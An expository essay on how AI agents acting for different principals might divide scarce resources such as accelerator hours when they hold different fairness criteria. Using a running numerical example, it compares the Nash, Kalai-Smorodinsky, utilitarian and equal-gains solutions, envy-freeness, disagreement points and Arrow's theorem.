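# Allocating goods at machine speed among AI agents with different fairness criteria

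## The problem, and one example used throughout

Software agents that run on large language models now buy, sell and schedule work for people and firms. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its *principal*. When agents with different principals need the same scarce resource, such as computing time or a shared budget, they have to divide it, and if they cannot agree they may all go without. Economists call this a bargaining problem and have had a mathematical theory of it since 1950.

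That theory offers several answers to what a good division is. One principal may have set up its agent to seek the largest total benefit and another to seek equal benefits, while a third may hold that whoever paid for the machines has first claim on them. An agent's *criterion* is its rule for ranking the possible allocations or picking the best one. A *mechanism* is a fixed procedure that takes the agents' reports and returns an allocation. The designer must build a mechanism that agents with different criteria will all accept, and that works for software making thousands of decisions in the time a person needs for one. The hard part is determining how far this can go when the parties share no values.

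### Different tastes and different criteria

Agreement is usually easier when people want different goods. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes two men, Bill and Jack, who barter small possessions without money. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Because their tastes differ, both gain from the trade, Bill by 12 points and Jack by 5 on Nash's numbers.

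A dispute about criteria looks different, and the same example contains a small one. The ball is worth 2 points to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill keeps it, the gains become 14 and 4, and the total rises from 17 to 18. An agent that maximises the total would therefore leave the ball with Bill. An agent that maximises the product of the gains would hand it to Jack, since 12 × 5 is 60 and 14 × 4 is only 56. Bill and Jack can know exactly what the ball is worth to each of them and still disagree about who should have it. (Nash would not have added the two men's points at all, because he regarded each man's unit as arbitrary. That refusal is itself a position in the dispute.)

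*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) named this kind of conflict *normative disagreement* and illustrated it with a small game. Two players each choose one of two concerts. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1; if both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each; if they choose differently, both get nothing. Bach gives the largest total, Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most, and choosing between them with a fair coin that both can see gives the largest product of expected payoffs (3 and 1.5). Two agents that hold firmly to different criteria will keep going to different concerts and earn zero, although neither is cheating.

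Cheating is a separate problem from disagreement about fairness. The Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of cheating, has one obvious cooperative outcome, and the risk is that an agent will depart from it for private gain. Punishment can deter cheating, but punishing an agent for having a different idea of fairness only adds to the loss. When Stastny and colleagues paired learning agents with different fairness criteria, cooperation fell sharply.

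Not every self-serving demand counts as a fairness criterion, though. Stastny and colleagues consider a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers (1, 11), but it has a lower total, greater inequality and a lower payoff for the worse-off player. No rule that treats the players alike would select it. Such rules also tend to select the same outcome when the players' positions are symmetric, so normative disagreement requires some asymmetry between the players.

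### Two agents and 100 hours

Agents A and B share 100 hours on an accelerator, a chip for training and running AI models. Each hour A uses gives its principal 3 points of benefit, but A can use at most 60 hours. Each hour B uses gives its principal 1 point, and B can use all 100. If they make no deal, the accelerator sits idle and both get 0. The agents cannot pay each other.

If A receives *h* hours, where *h* runs from 0 to 60, and B receives the rest, A's payoff is *x* = 3*h* and B's is *y* = 100 − *h*. The *feasible set* contains all combinations of payoffs that some division of the goods can produce. On a graph, it is a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (180, 0), (180, 40) and (0, 100), where A's payoff comes first. Points inside the region leave some hours idle. The *disagreement point* is the pair of payoffs the agents get if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). *Cooperative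 Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) stresses that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any agent can bring about the disagreement point alone.

An allocation is *Pareto-efficient* when no agent can gain unless another loses, and the *Pareto frontier* is the set of all such allocations. In the example, the frontier is the sloping edge from (0, 100) to (180, 40), along which B loses 1 point for every 3 that A gains. Every division that wastes no hours lies on this edge, so efficiency rules out waste but doesn't determine how to divide the hours between A and B.

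To apply a fairness criterion, a program needs a *welfare function*, a formula that scores every allocation. Four are standard, and in their formulas *x*₀ and *y*₀ are the disagreement payoffs, while *X* and *Y* are the most each agent could get from a deal without leaving the other worse off than if there were no deal. In this example, *X* is 180 and *Y* is 100.

The *utilitarian criterion* selects the allocation with the largest sum of payoffs. The sum is 3*h* + (100 − *h*), or 100 + 2*h*, so it rises with every hour given to A. A therefore gets 60 hours, which is its limit.

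The *Nash solution* maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point. Here that product is 3*h*(100 − *h*), which peaks at 7,500 at 50 hours and falls to 7,200 at 60 hours.

The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* comes from *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975). It picks the efficient allocation that gives every agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Setting 3*h*/180 equal to (100 − *h*)/100 gives *h* = 37.5 hours, and each agent gets 62.5% of its best case.

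The *equal-gains criterion*, which the literature calls the egalitarian solution, picks the efficient allocation at which both agents gain the same amount. Setting 3*h* equal to 100 − *h* gives A 25 hours and each agent 75 points. Equal gains are not always efficient. If A could use only 20 hours, gains of 60 each would leave 20 hours idle. Stastny and colleagues' version maximises the smaller of the two gains among efficient allocations, so it would give A 60 points and B 80.

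| Criterion | Formula | Hours to A | Payoffs (A, B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | maximise *x* + *y* | 60 | (180, 40) | 220 |
| Nash | maximise (*x* − *x*₀)(*y* − *y*₀) | 50 | (150, 50) | 200 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | efficient, with (*x* − *x*₀)/(*X* − *x*₀) = (*y* − *y*₀)/(*Y* − *y*₀) | 37.5 | (112.5, 62.5) | 175 |
| Equal gains | efficient, with *x* − *x*₀ = *y* − *y*₀ | 25 | (75, 75) | 150 |

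If A insists on the utilitarian division and B on equal gains, their proposals differ by 35 hours and the machine stands idle. Any of the four divisions would give A at least 75 points and B at least 40, so even though the agents share no criterion, each would do better under the other's proposal than with no agreement.

In this example, each agent's criterion also happens to serve its interest, so the payoffs can't rule out that its appeal to fairness is just a cover for self-interest. But an agent's criterion can also work against its interest. A charity might instruct A to insist on equal gains, which would leave A with 105 fewer points than the utilitarian division. A mechanism usually has to work without knowing whether an agent is committed to its criterion or using it as a cover.

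Money would resolve much of the dispute. If points were dollars and A could pay B, A would take its 60 hours and pay B 70 dollars, leaving each agent with 110. That result satisfies all four criteria, including the utilitarian one, which depends only on the total and not on how the agents split it. Nash observed that bargainers with a common medium of exchange should each make the same money profit. The choice of criterion matters most where side payments are impossible or where the principals do not measure their gains in a common unit.

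Claims of entitlement are harder to represent in the model. Kıbrıs points out that the standard theory treats two negotiations as the same problem whenever their feasible sets and disagreement points match, regardless of their history. If B's principal paid for 70 of the 100 hours, the payoffs don't reflect it. A designer can account for this by changing the disagreement point, or by using a weighted Nash solution, which raises each agent's gain to the power of its weight. With weights of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, A receives 30 hours.

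### The axioms that separate the criteria

Theorists compare these criteria using axioms, which are properties that one might want a rule to have. Three axioms account for most of the differences in the table.

*Scale invariance* requires the division to stay the same when one agent's unit of measurement changes. Suppose B's principal starts counting in quarter-points, so that an hour scores 4 instead of 1. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still give A 50 and 37.5 hours, respectively. Equal gains now gives A about 57 hours instead of 25, and the utilitarian criterion gives A none instead of 60. These last two criteria compare one agent's points with the other's, so they make sense only if a point means the same thing for both agents. Anyone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless will insist on scale invariance, but someone who thinks an hour really does three times as much good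 in A's hands will object that the axiom ignores the most important fact in the case.

Under *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, an agreement should stand when other options disappear, as long as the agreed one is still available. Nash's argument for his solution depends on this condition, as the example shows. Without A's 60-hour limit, and with A's payoff counted in units of 3 points, the payoffs are *h* and 100 − *h*. This problem is symmetric, so two agents with equal standing should split the hours 50–50. Restoring the limit eliminates only divisions that nobody had chosen, so the answer should still be 50. In his general proof, Nash likewise rescales the payoffs, encloses the feasible set in a symmetric one, solves the symmetric problem, and shrinks the set back to the original.

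Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected that last step. The limit lowers A's best possible outcome from 300 points to 180, and in their view this should weaken A's claim. Their solution therefore cuts A's share from 50 hours to 37.5. They replaced Nash's axiom with *monotonicity*, which requires that an agent not end up worse off when the feasible set grows and the other agent's best case stays the same.

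The Nash solution breaks this requirement. Suppose A's older software earned 3 points an hour for the first 40 hours and 1 point an hour after that, up to 100 hours. The best cases were 180 and 100, as they are now, and the Nash solution gave A 40 hours, with payoffs of (120, 60). An upgrade then turns the old problem into the running example. The upgrade adds new feasible combinations of payoffs, removes none, and leaves the best cases unchanged, but the Nash solution now gives B 50 points instead of 60. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 37.5 hours both before and after the upgrade.

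A stronger form of monotonicity requires that no agent lose when the feasible set grows. Of the four criteria, only equal gains meets this requirement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fails it because raising A's limit from 50 hours to 60 increases A's share from 33.3 hours to 37.5 but reduces B's from 66.7 points to 62.5. Stastny and colleagues credit the solution with "resource monotonicity" without mentioning that it fails the stronger form. Kıbrıs distinguishes the two forms, and this example is consistent with his distinction.

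| Property | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | no | yes | yes | no |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Monotonicity | no | no | weaker form only | strong form |
| No agent below its disagreement payoff | no | yes | yes | yes |

The utilitarian criterion fails in the last row because its formula does not contain the disagreement point. If B could earn 45 points elsewhere, the utilitarian division would still give it only 40, and B would reject the deal. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives this as the reason theorists do not usually count the utilitarian criterion as a bargaining solution. A simple fix is to maximise the sum only over deals that leave nobody worse off than they would be with no deal.

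### Goods that do not divide

Whole servers and software licences can't be divided as smoothly as hours. *Fair Allocation of Goods and Chores* (Mishra, Padala and Gujar, 2023) surveys a different family of criteria that is common for such goods. An allocation is *envy-free* if no agent prefers another agent's bundle to its own. Each agent judges every bundle by its own values, so the test doesn't require comparing one agent's points with another's. In the running example, the only envy-free way to allocate all 100 hours is to give each agent 50, which is also the Nash solution.

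When goods are indivisible, envy-freeness may be impossible. If the only good is one server and two agents want it, the agent that doesn't get it will envy the other. Researchers therefore use weaker versions. Under *envy-freeness up to one good*, an agent may envy another only if removing the most valuable item from the other's bundle would end the envy. A stricter version requires that removing even the least valuable item would end it.

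Suppose two agents both value three servers at 6, 3 and 2. If one agent gets the 6 and the 2, the other gets only the 3 and envies the first. This allocation passes the looser test because removing the 6 from the first agent's share would end the envy, but it fails the stricter test because removing the 2 would not. Giving one agent the 6 and the other agent the 3 and the 2 passes both tests.

An agent's *maximin share* is the value it could guarantee itself by dividing all the goods into as many bundles as there are agents and then taking the worst bundle. With these servers, the best division puts the server worth 6 in one bundle and the servers worth 3 and 2 in the other, so the maximin share is 5. Half the total value is 5.5, and no allocation can give both agents that much.

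### What machine speed adds

People who disagree about fairness can stop and talk about it, but fast agents mostly cannot refer the question back to anyone. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes designs for agent markets, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation" between personal assistants and note that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant. As a warning, they cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which many researchers blame on automated trading. Principals therefore have to choose fairness criteria, and decide how much an agent may bend them, before the agents meet. Stastny and colleagues start from this situation, in which companies train their agents separately and deploy them without coordinating.

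Speed also brings repetition, so an unfair margin too small to argue over once can become large after ten thousand rounds. But repetition also lets A and B take turns. If they alternate between the utilitarian and the equal-gains divisions, A averages 42.5 hours, the payoffs average (127.5, 57.5), and no hours go to waste.

Haggling changes when the bargainers lose little by waiting. In the best-known model, two bargainers take turns making offers, and each delay makes a deal worth less to them. Kıbrıs reports that Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed that the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the bargainers become more patient. Since a deal loses almost no value in a millisecond, two fast agents that know each other's payoffs and care only about their own should end up near 50 hours. The result does not extend to agents that would reject a profitable deal because they consider it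 unfair.

Software can also make commitments that people find hard to make. A principal can publish its agent's code, or give it to a third party that runs it unchanged, and the other side can then check how the agent will respond to each proposal. This makes both promises and threats believable.

Markets of such agents already exist. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running Claude models traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees during one week in December 2025. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, haggling in ordinary language with no set protocol and no human intervention once trading had begun. Parallel runs compared a stronger model with a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, where the median price was $12. Participants did not notice the difference, and on a scale where 4 means fair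 to both sides, they rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. The traders were volunteers from a single company and the sums were small, but the result is a reason not to rely on people's impressions afterwards to catch a lopsided division.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed in September, with agents trading books for employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books matched its employee's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, and much less because of how they traded. Errors in such rankings will carry over into any fair division computed from them.

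Commercial versions are also appearing. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire one another and settle payments on their own, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Eisenstein, 2026) tests a market in which self-interested agents bid for the steps of a larger task. The market worked under imperfect competition but failed with no competition, and exact copies of one agent competed their profits away to nothing. An auction suits agents that have money and want to win, but it doesn't account for what each agent considers a fair division.

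### The designer's tasks

Each decision in building a mechanism for such agents limits the ones after it, so the order matters.

1. Fix the problem itself: the goods, the feasible set, the disagreement point and the units in which agents report their gains. If B had an outside offer worth 30 points, the Nash solution would give A 35 hours instead of 50.
2. Decide which guarantees to provide, since each of the four criteria lacks at least one property in the table above.
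3. Choose how to turn several criteria into one allocation. The agents might vote, weight the criteria or draw lots; they might concede step by step; or each might accept a deal while keeping its own criterion.
4. Settle what agents may commit to in advance, and what happens when their commitments clash.
5. Make the procedure fast enough to run, on reports that agents may have reason to distort. Under equal gains, A would receive 50 hours instead of 25 simply by claiming that an hour is worth 1 point to it.
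6. Test the procedure on learning agents, language models and people before anyone's budget depends on it.

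## What the agents must agree on before they bargain

Each of the four criteria produces a division only once the bargaining problem has been defined. Someone must first decide who the parties are, what they are dividing, how to record their payoffs, what happens if talks fail, and who enforces the result. Nash could set much of this aside because he assumed two highly rational, equally skilled bargainers who fully know each other's preferences. Agents built by different companies may disagree on any of these points, and such a disagreement can affect who gets as many hours as a dispute over fairness can.

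### Who counts

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses *standing* for the question of whose values enter a collective decision. He argues that designers have to answer it themselves, because only a procedure's initial members can decide whether to change its membership. Women in the United States and other countries, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

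In the running example, A's share can depend on how many agents B's principal sends. Suppose B's principal is a firm with two departments, and each sends its own agent. Each department gets 1 point an hour and could use all 100 hours. The Nash solution now maximises the product of three gains, and A's share drops from 50 hours to 33.3. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution it drops from 37.5 to 23.1, and under equal gains from 25 to 14.3. Only the utilitarian division stays the same, because the total doesn't depend on how the departments split B's hours. Copying a software agent costs almost nothing, so a designer who uses one of the other three criteria needs a rule about how many agents a principal may send, and a way to check that principals follow it.

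Other parties have no agent. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers. Fast driving saves them time while everyone else bears the pollution, and according to a study he cites, programming alone can change a car's energy efficiency by 13%. He raises the same problem for children (about a quarter of humanity is under 15), future generations, animals and AI systems themselves. Most of them cannot refuse a deal, so a bargaining model that depends on consent does not protect them unless a designer appoints someone to bargain for them.

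### Which goods are on the table

The scope of a deal can create a conflict between criteria or remove one. Suppose a second accelerator becomes available with the values reversed, so B gets 3 points an hour for up to 60 hours and A gets 1 point an hour for up to 100. If the agents apply the Nash solution to each machine separately, each ends up with 200 points. If they bargain over both machines at once, each can take 60 hours on the machine where it earns more and 40 on the other, for 220 points each. All four criteria select that division, so bargaining over both machines resolves a dispute that would continue if either agent insisted on settling them one at a time.

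The agents must also agree on whether paying for hours settles who gets them. If B's principal paid for 70 of the 100 hours, B may argue that those hours are not up for division. B is then sure of 70 points, and the Nash solution gives A 15 of the remaining 30 hours. The weighted Nash solution, which the previous section applied to the same payment, gives A 30. The agents could therefore agree on who paid for what and on the Nash solution, but still disagree over 15 hours.

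### Whose points are worth what

The table shows how many hours A receives as the number of points the mechanism records for each hour A uses changes. Everything else stays the same, including B's rate of 1.

| Points recorded per hour for A | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 50 | 37.5 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50 | 37.5 | 60 |

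At 1.5 points, equal gains requires 1.5*h* = 100 − *h*, so A gets 40 hours. At 0.6 points, equality would take 62.5 hours, but A can use only 60, so the closest efficient division gives A all 60. The utilitarian criterion gives A 60 hours at any rate above 1 and nothing at any rate below it, so A goes from 60 hours in the top row to none in the bottom row. The two scale-invariant solutions give the same division at every rate, because a change of unit multiplies every product of gains by the same number and scales A's gain and A's best case by the same factor.

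A program cannot maximise the total without an exchange rate between A's points and B's, and A's behaviour cannot reveal one. An agent's choices, including its choices among gambles, show only how much it cares about one option relative to its other options. If someone multiplied all its scores by 5, it would make the same choices. One agent can therefore demand 60 hours for A and another 0, even if both accept the utilitarian criterion and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

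Sometimes the principals do share a unit. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers adding up payoffs suitable when they have an absolute meaning, for example when they express willingness to pay. Using willingness to pay still involves a judgement, because a rich principal will pay more than a poor one for the same benefit. The scale-invariant solutions need no exchange rate between the principals' utilities, but they ignore one even when everybody accepts it.

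A compromise is to rescale each agent's payoffs before adding them. *Relative utilitarianism*, which Peitler defends, sets each agent's disagreement payoff at 0 and its best outcome at 1, then picks the allocation with the largest sum. In the running example, an hour raises A's payoff by 1/60 of its range and B's by 1/100, so A gets 60 hours whatever units it reports in.

This protection also lets B gain by becoming less capable, or by pretending to be. Suppose B's software can use only 50 hours. An hour is now worth 1/50 to B, more than A's 1/60, so the rule gives A 50 hours instead of 60, and B gains 10. The old division is still available, and the only efficient divisions removed are ones the rule had not chosen, so the rule breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. Peitler accepts this because the full axiom conflicts with his others, and he keeps a weaker version that the Kalai-Smorodinsky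 solution also satisfies.

One of those other axioms requires that an option that is best when lotteries are unavailable still be among the best when they are available. The Nash solution violates this axiom. When two agents want one server, it selects a fair coin flip and ranks that above giving the server to either agent. Under standard expected-utility theory, a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, so the coin flip cannot be better than both outcomes.

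Peitler replies that the many people who will prefer a coin toss may value the public ceremony of equal treatment, which a secret toss would not provide, or may want protection against a biased arbitrator. He adds that the American Arbitration Association reports a clear decision for one party in over 94.5% of its cases. His rule permits a coin toss to break ties, but it scores "always A" just as highly, so a mechanism that allocates a server ten thousand times needs a separate rule for ties.

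Rescaling also treats the distance from nothing to one's best outcome as equally important for everyone. A hospital scheduling surgery and a hobbyist rendering a film both run from 0 to 1. Anyone who rejects that equality has a reason to reject the sum. (The same difficulty arises for mechanisms that average several welfare functions.)

Peitler also designed a game that discourages inflated scores. Each agent proposes an allocation along with a score between 0 and 1 for every agent. If the proposals differ, the one with the highest total score goes to the agents for approval. An agent that refuses gets a payoff equal to the score the proposal assigned to it, and the others get their disagreement payoffs. If A proposed 60 hours for itself and gave B a score of 0.7 when B's true score was 0.4, B would refuse and get 0.7. In equilibrium, all the agents propose the same best allocation, which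 takes effect at once.

### What happens without a deal

Under the Nash solution, A loses half an hour for each extra point in B's disagreement payoff and gains a sixth of an hour for each extra point in its own. Agents therefore have a reason to exaggerate their outside offers. If B claims an outside offer that A does not believe, the two can apply the same solution and still arrive at different divisions.

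An agent can also worsen the other side's position. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's theory to situations involving threats. Suppose A commits to jamming a shared network if talks fail, which would take 30 points from each agent. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−30, −30), and the Nash solution raises A's share from 50 hours to 60, although A never has to carry out the threat. On this frontier, the solution keeps A's gain three times as large as B's, so when both gains grow by 30 points, A needs more hours to restore the ratio. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves only from 37.5 hours to 39. The equal-gains solution does not move, though it would if only B lost points.

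In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics replace the fixed disagreement point with a function that gives the outcome of a fight over any set of stakes. In their example, two siblings must divide an inheritance of ten euros. A legal battle would waste seven euros and leave the stronger sibling with two and the weaker with one. Neither will accept less than that, so they can set those three euros aside and argue about the other seven. A fight over the seven would again favour the stronger sibling two to one, so they can set aside part of that money in the same ratio, and repeat this until nothing is left to dispute. The stronger sibling ends up with 6.67 euros and the weaker with 3.33. The Nash solution, which starts from (2, 1) and splits the remaining seven euros equally, gives them 5.5 and 4.5.

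Esteban and Sákovics offer this as an account of how power shapes agreements, but it has an obvious drawback as a mechanism design. Two equally strong siblings would get 5 euros each under either method. A sibling who becomes twice as strong as the other gains 0.5 euros under the Nash solution and 1.67 under theirs, so their method gives agents a much stronger reason to build up their strength. It also requires that a fight leave at least one agent with something. In the running example, both agents get 0 if bargaining fails, which eliminates no division, so the method cannot start narrowing the options.

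Sometimes nobody can say what would happen if the agents failed to agree. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, imagines two roommates in the only available apartment in town who must agree on cleaning, music and guests. If they fail, they will still live together and settle into some pattern. His method chooses the reference outcome and the solution together, as the pair of feasible outcomes with the largest product of the agents' gains from the first to the second. In the running example, the reference outcome is (0, 0), since no feasible outcome is worse for either agent, and A gets 50 hours.

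This means the agents no longer have to argue over the disagreement point, but the feasible set matters more. If the jammed network counts as a feasible outcome, it becomes the reference point, and A gets 60 hours again. Vartiainen's roommates consider only self-enforcing rules, which neither would want to break if the other kept them. The same restriction would exclude threats that an agent would not carry out.

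### Who enforces the result

Suppose A runs its jobs first and must then release the machine to B. If B thinks there is a one-in-five chance that A will keep running, B values its 50 hours at only 40 points and would need 62.5 hours to expect 50. If A knows it will release the machine on time, it may see that demand as greedy. A cloud provider that controls access can remove the problem if both agents trust it. If only one does, they will disagree about which divisions are safe to accept.

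Repeated dealings can replace an enforcer. *Morals From Rationality Alone?* (Messina and Wiens, 2020) draws on the *folk theorem*, a standard result. Roughly, any division that gives each party more than conflict would can be stable if the parties care enough about the future, because breaking it brings the conflict back. In the running example, this covers every division that gives both agents some hours, so repetition can keep an agreement stable but doesn't determine which division the agents choose.

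### Agreement on a procedure without agreement on values

This is a lot for parties who share no values to agree on, and philosophers and economists have long disputed whether they can.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock looked for political rules that everyone would accept, rather than judging rules by an outside standard of the public good. Unanimity is too slow for daily decisions, so they wanted it for the choice of rules, which could then let majorities or officials decide particular cases. They expected agreement on rules to be easier because people choosing a lasting rule do not know which side of later disputes they will be on.

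That idea works well on the running example. Suppose the agents will share the accelerator many times, and each is equally likely to have the 3-point jobs on any day. An agent's average payoff per round is 110 under the utilitarian criterion, 100 under Nash, 87.5 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 75 under equal gains. Both agents would vote for the utilitarian rule if they care only about their own average. Each agent only has to compare its own payoffs in the two roles, not its points with the other's. They would still agree as long as each has more than a one-in-four chance of being in the favoured role.

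Critics object that unanimity favours whoever does well out of the existing situation, since that party can veto any change. If B knows it will never have the 3-point jobs, it will block the utilitarian rule forever. Defenders answer that the winners from a change can compensate the losers. Buchanan added in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) that any peaceful change must start from the status quo, even if the status quo is unjust. Compensation answers the objection only where the parties can pay each other, and A and B cannot. Uncertainty about roles, meanwhile, removes only conflicts of interest. An agent whose principal holds that equal gains are right in themselves has no reason to care that its average would rise to 110. Unanimity is also a rule for choosing rules, so it needs a justification too, and it cannot supply its own.

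John Rawls's theory of justice asks which principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society. One result is the difference principle, under which economic inequalities must benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls accepted that free citizens will continue to hold different religions and philosophies. He hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which each group supports the same political principles for its own reasons. He distinguished this from a truce, which lasts only until the balance of power changes.

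The running example contains a small version of such a consensus. An agent that wants no one to envy anyone and an agent that wants the largest product of gains will both support 50 hours, and neither has to accept the other's reason. But such an overlap isn't guaranteed. There is no allocation that both a utilitarian agent and an agent that wants equal gains would support.

The philosopher Ryan Muldoon makes a version of this objection, arguing, according to Syndicate's *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, that Rawls's contract relies heavily on citizens being alike and having access to a complete and final theory of justice. Rawls answers that he is addressing reasonable citizens, who want fair terms of cooperation, and that a truce can grow into a consensus as people come to value the institutions they live under. His answer may describe the history of religious toleration in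 Europe, but it is less useful for agents from separate companies that meet once, for a few milliseconds.

The philosopher Michael Moehler tries to do without the shared commitment. Moehler (2019) says the theory in his book *Minimal Morality* is for societies that may include liberal, nonliberal and even nonmoral agents. Its first level is ordinary morality, which governs where people share moral ideals. Its second level applies when they don't and a conflict threatens to turn violent, and it appeals only to their interest in lasting peace. Under this second level, people should first secure everyone's minimum standard of living, if the disputed goods allow it, and then divide the rest according to bargaining power.

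Moehler (2010) had earlier presented this as a fix for Nash's solution in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, because Nash's solution can leave a weak party with too little to live on and therefore a reason to fight. In the running example, suppose B's principal needs 60 points to stay in business. The ordinary Nash division gives B only 50. Raising B's starting point to 60 gives A 20 hours and B 80 points.

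David Gauthier had earlier tried to derive moral rules from self-interest with the bargaining theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Moehler recounts that critics found moral premises hidden in the theory, and that Gauthier abandoned it in 1993 in favour of the Nash solution.

Messina and Wiens make a similar objection to Moehler. He argues that his principle is the only rational one, but he compares it with just two alternatives, in which one side always takes everything. Once they add percentage splits, any split that gives both sides more than a fight would is also rational, provided each side expects the other to follow it. If one party expects the other to offer him 3/8 and no more, and a fight would leave him with less, accepting 3/8 is rational even if he is strong enough to hope for 3/4. Moehler can reply that rational agents must be free to defend their interests with whatever power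 they have. Messina and Wiens answer, convincingly, that standard rationality requires only that agents do as well as they can given what they expect of others.

Their other objection concerns the guaranteed minimum. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 and each needs 30. A fight would leave the stronger with 60 and the weaker with 10. The Nash solution gives them 75 and 25. On Messina and Wiens's formula, Moehler's principle gives them 55 and 45, so the stronger party would rather fight. They prove that this happens whenever the Nash solution gives the weaker party less than it needs.

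The proof depends on counting the guarantee twice. They take the missing 20 out of the pot, then also raise the weaker party's starting point to 30 when dividing the remainder. Raising the starting point alone, as in the example with B, gives 65 and 35, so both sides gain from peace. Moehler's principle is therefore more workable than they allow, as long as the pot can cover one side's minimum plus what the other could win by fighting. But the stronger party would still prefer 75, and the weaker party's threat to refuse 25 is doubtful when fighting would bring it only 10.

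A related debate in psychology is about how people judge such deals. *Resource-rational contractualism* proposes that moral rules are shortcuts to the agreements people would reach if they had time to negotiate everything. This idea is attractive for agents that have to decide quickly. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, reply that strategic self-interest cannot explain moral judgement between unequal parties without independent standards of fairness.

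Moehler's approach also needs more prior agreement than its name suggests. In the notes to his 2010 article, he assumes that members of society agree on what counts as a minimum standard of living and how to measure it, and that the parties accept the disagreement point. These are two of the matters most open to dispute among agents. In the running example, every point B adds to its claimed minimum takes half an hour from A. His later work sets aside any special duties towards minors, the elderly and the handicapped, who often have little bargaining power. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* concedes that theories of this kind cannot guarantee protection for the vulnerable, and suggests that their defenders must argue that such a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice.

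The theory also applies only to agents that prefer peace on almost any terms to conflict. Messina and Wiens note that Moehler excludes those who would fight for their favoured moral principle. The theory therefore does not cover an agent that would rather leave the accelerator idle than accept a division it considers wrong.

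## Which guarantees cannot be had together

An agent that refuses any division it considers wrong might still accept a fair vote on which division is right. Each agent would rank the allocations by its own criterion, and a fixed rule would combine these rankings into a single ranking for the group. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can satisfy all of a short list of modest conditions. Later theorems extend the problem to agents that lie about their rankings and to agents that vote on the rule itself. In each case the designer has to give up at least one condition, and giving up some does much less harm than giving up others.

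### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem, known mainly as a result about elections, applies directly to agents with rival criteria. Arrow's rankings "refer to the values of individuals rather than to their tastes", where tastes concern what an individual receives and values include standards of fairness. One of his examples is a believer in equality who ranks societies by how equal their incomes are. Arrow also built on the work of the economist Abram Bergson, who scored each state of society with a formula called a welfare function. Arrow described his own problem as, in effect, choosing which of these formulas to apply.

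The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule works for every combination of rankings that the agents might hold.
- *Social ordering:* the result is a consistent ranking, possibly with ties. If the group puts X above Y and Y above Z, it also puts X above Z.
- *Weak Pareto:* if every agent ranks one allocation above another, so does the group.
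- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no agent whose strict preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the group's ranking of two allocations depends only on how the agents rank those two.

With at least two agents and three allocations, no rule satisfies all five. (Nash's axiom has the same name as the last condition but a different content. It concerns what happens when options disappear, whereas Arrow's condition compares the results of different sets of rankings.)

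Majority voting shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose three agents must choose among three allocations of goods to three recipients. One agent ranks the allocations by total payoff and another by the payoff of the worst-off recipient. The third ranks them by recipient 1's payoff, on the grounds that recipient 1 supplied the goods.

| Allocation | Payoffs | Total | Worst-off | Recipient 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
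| X | (5, 14, 1) | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Y | (4, 6, 5) | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | (6, 2, 3) | 11 | 2 | 6 |

The total-payoff agent ranks X first, Y second and Z third. The worst-off agent ranks them Y, Z, X, and the entitlement agent ranks them Z, X, Y. X therefore beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. The group's preferences form a cycle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century.

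A program that holds the votes one after another will still return an answer, but whoever sets the order can obtain X, Y or Z. If X faces Y first and the winner then faces Z, the result is Z. If Y faces Z first, the result is X, and if X faces Z first, the result is Y.

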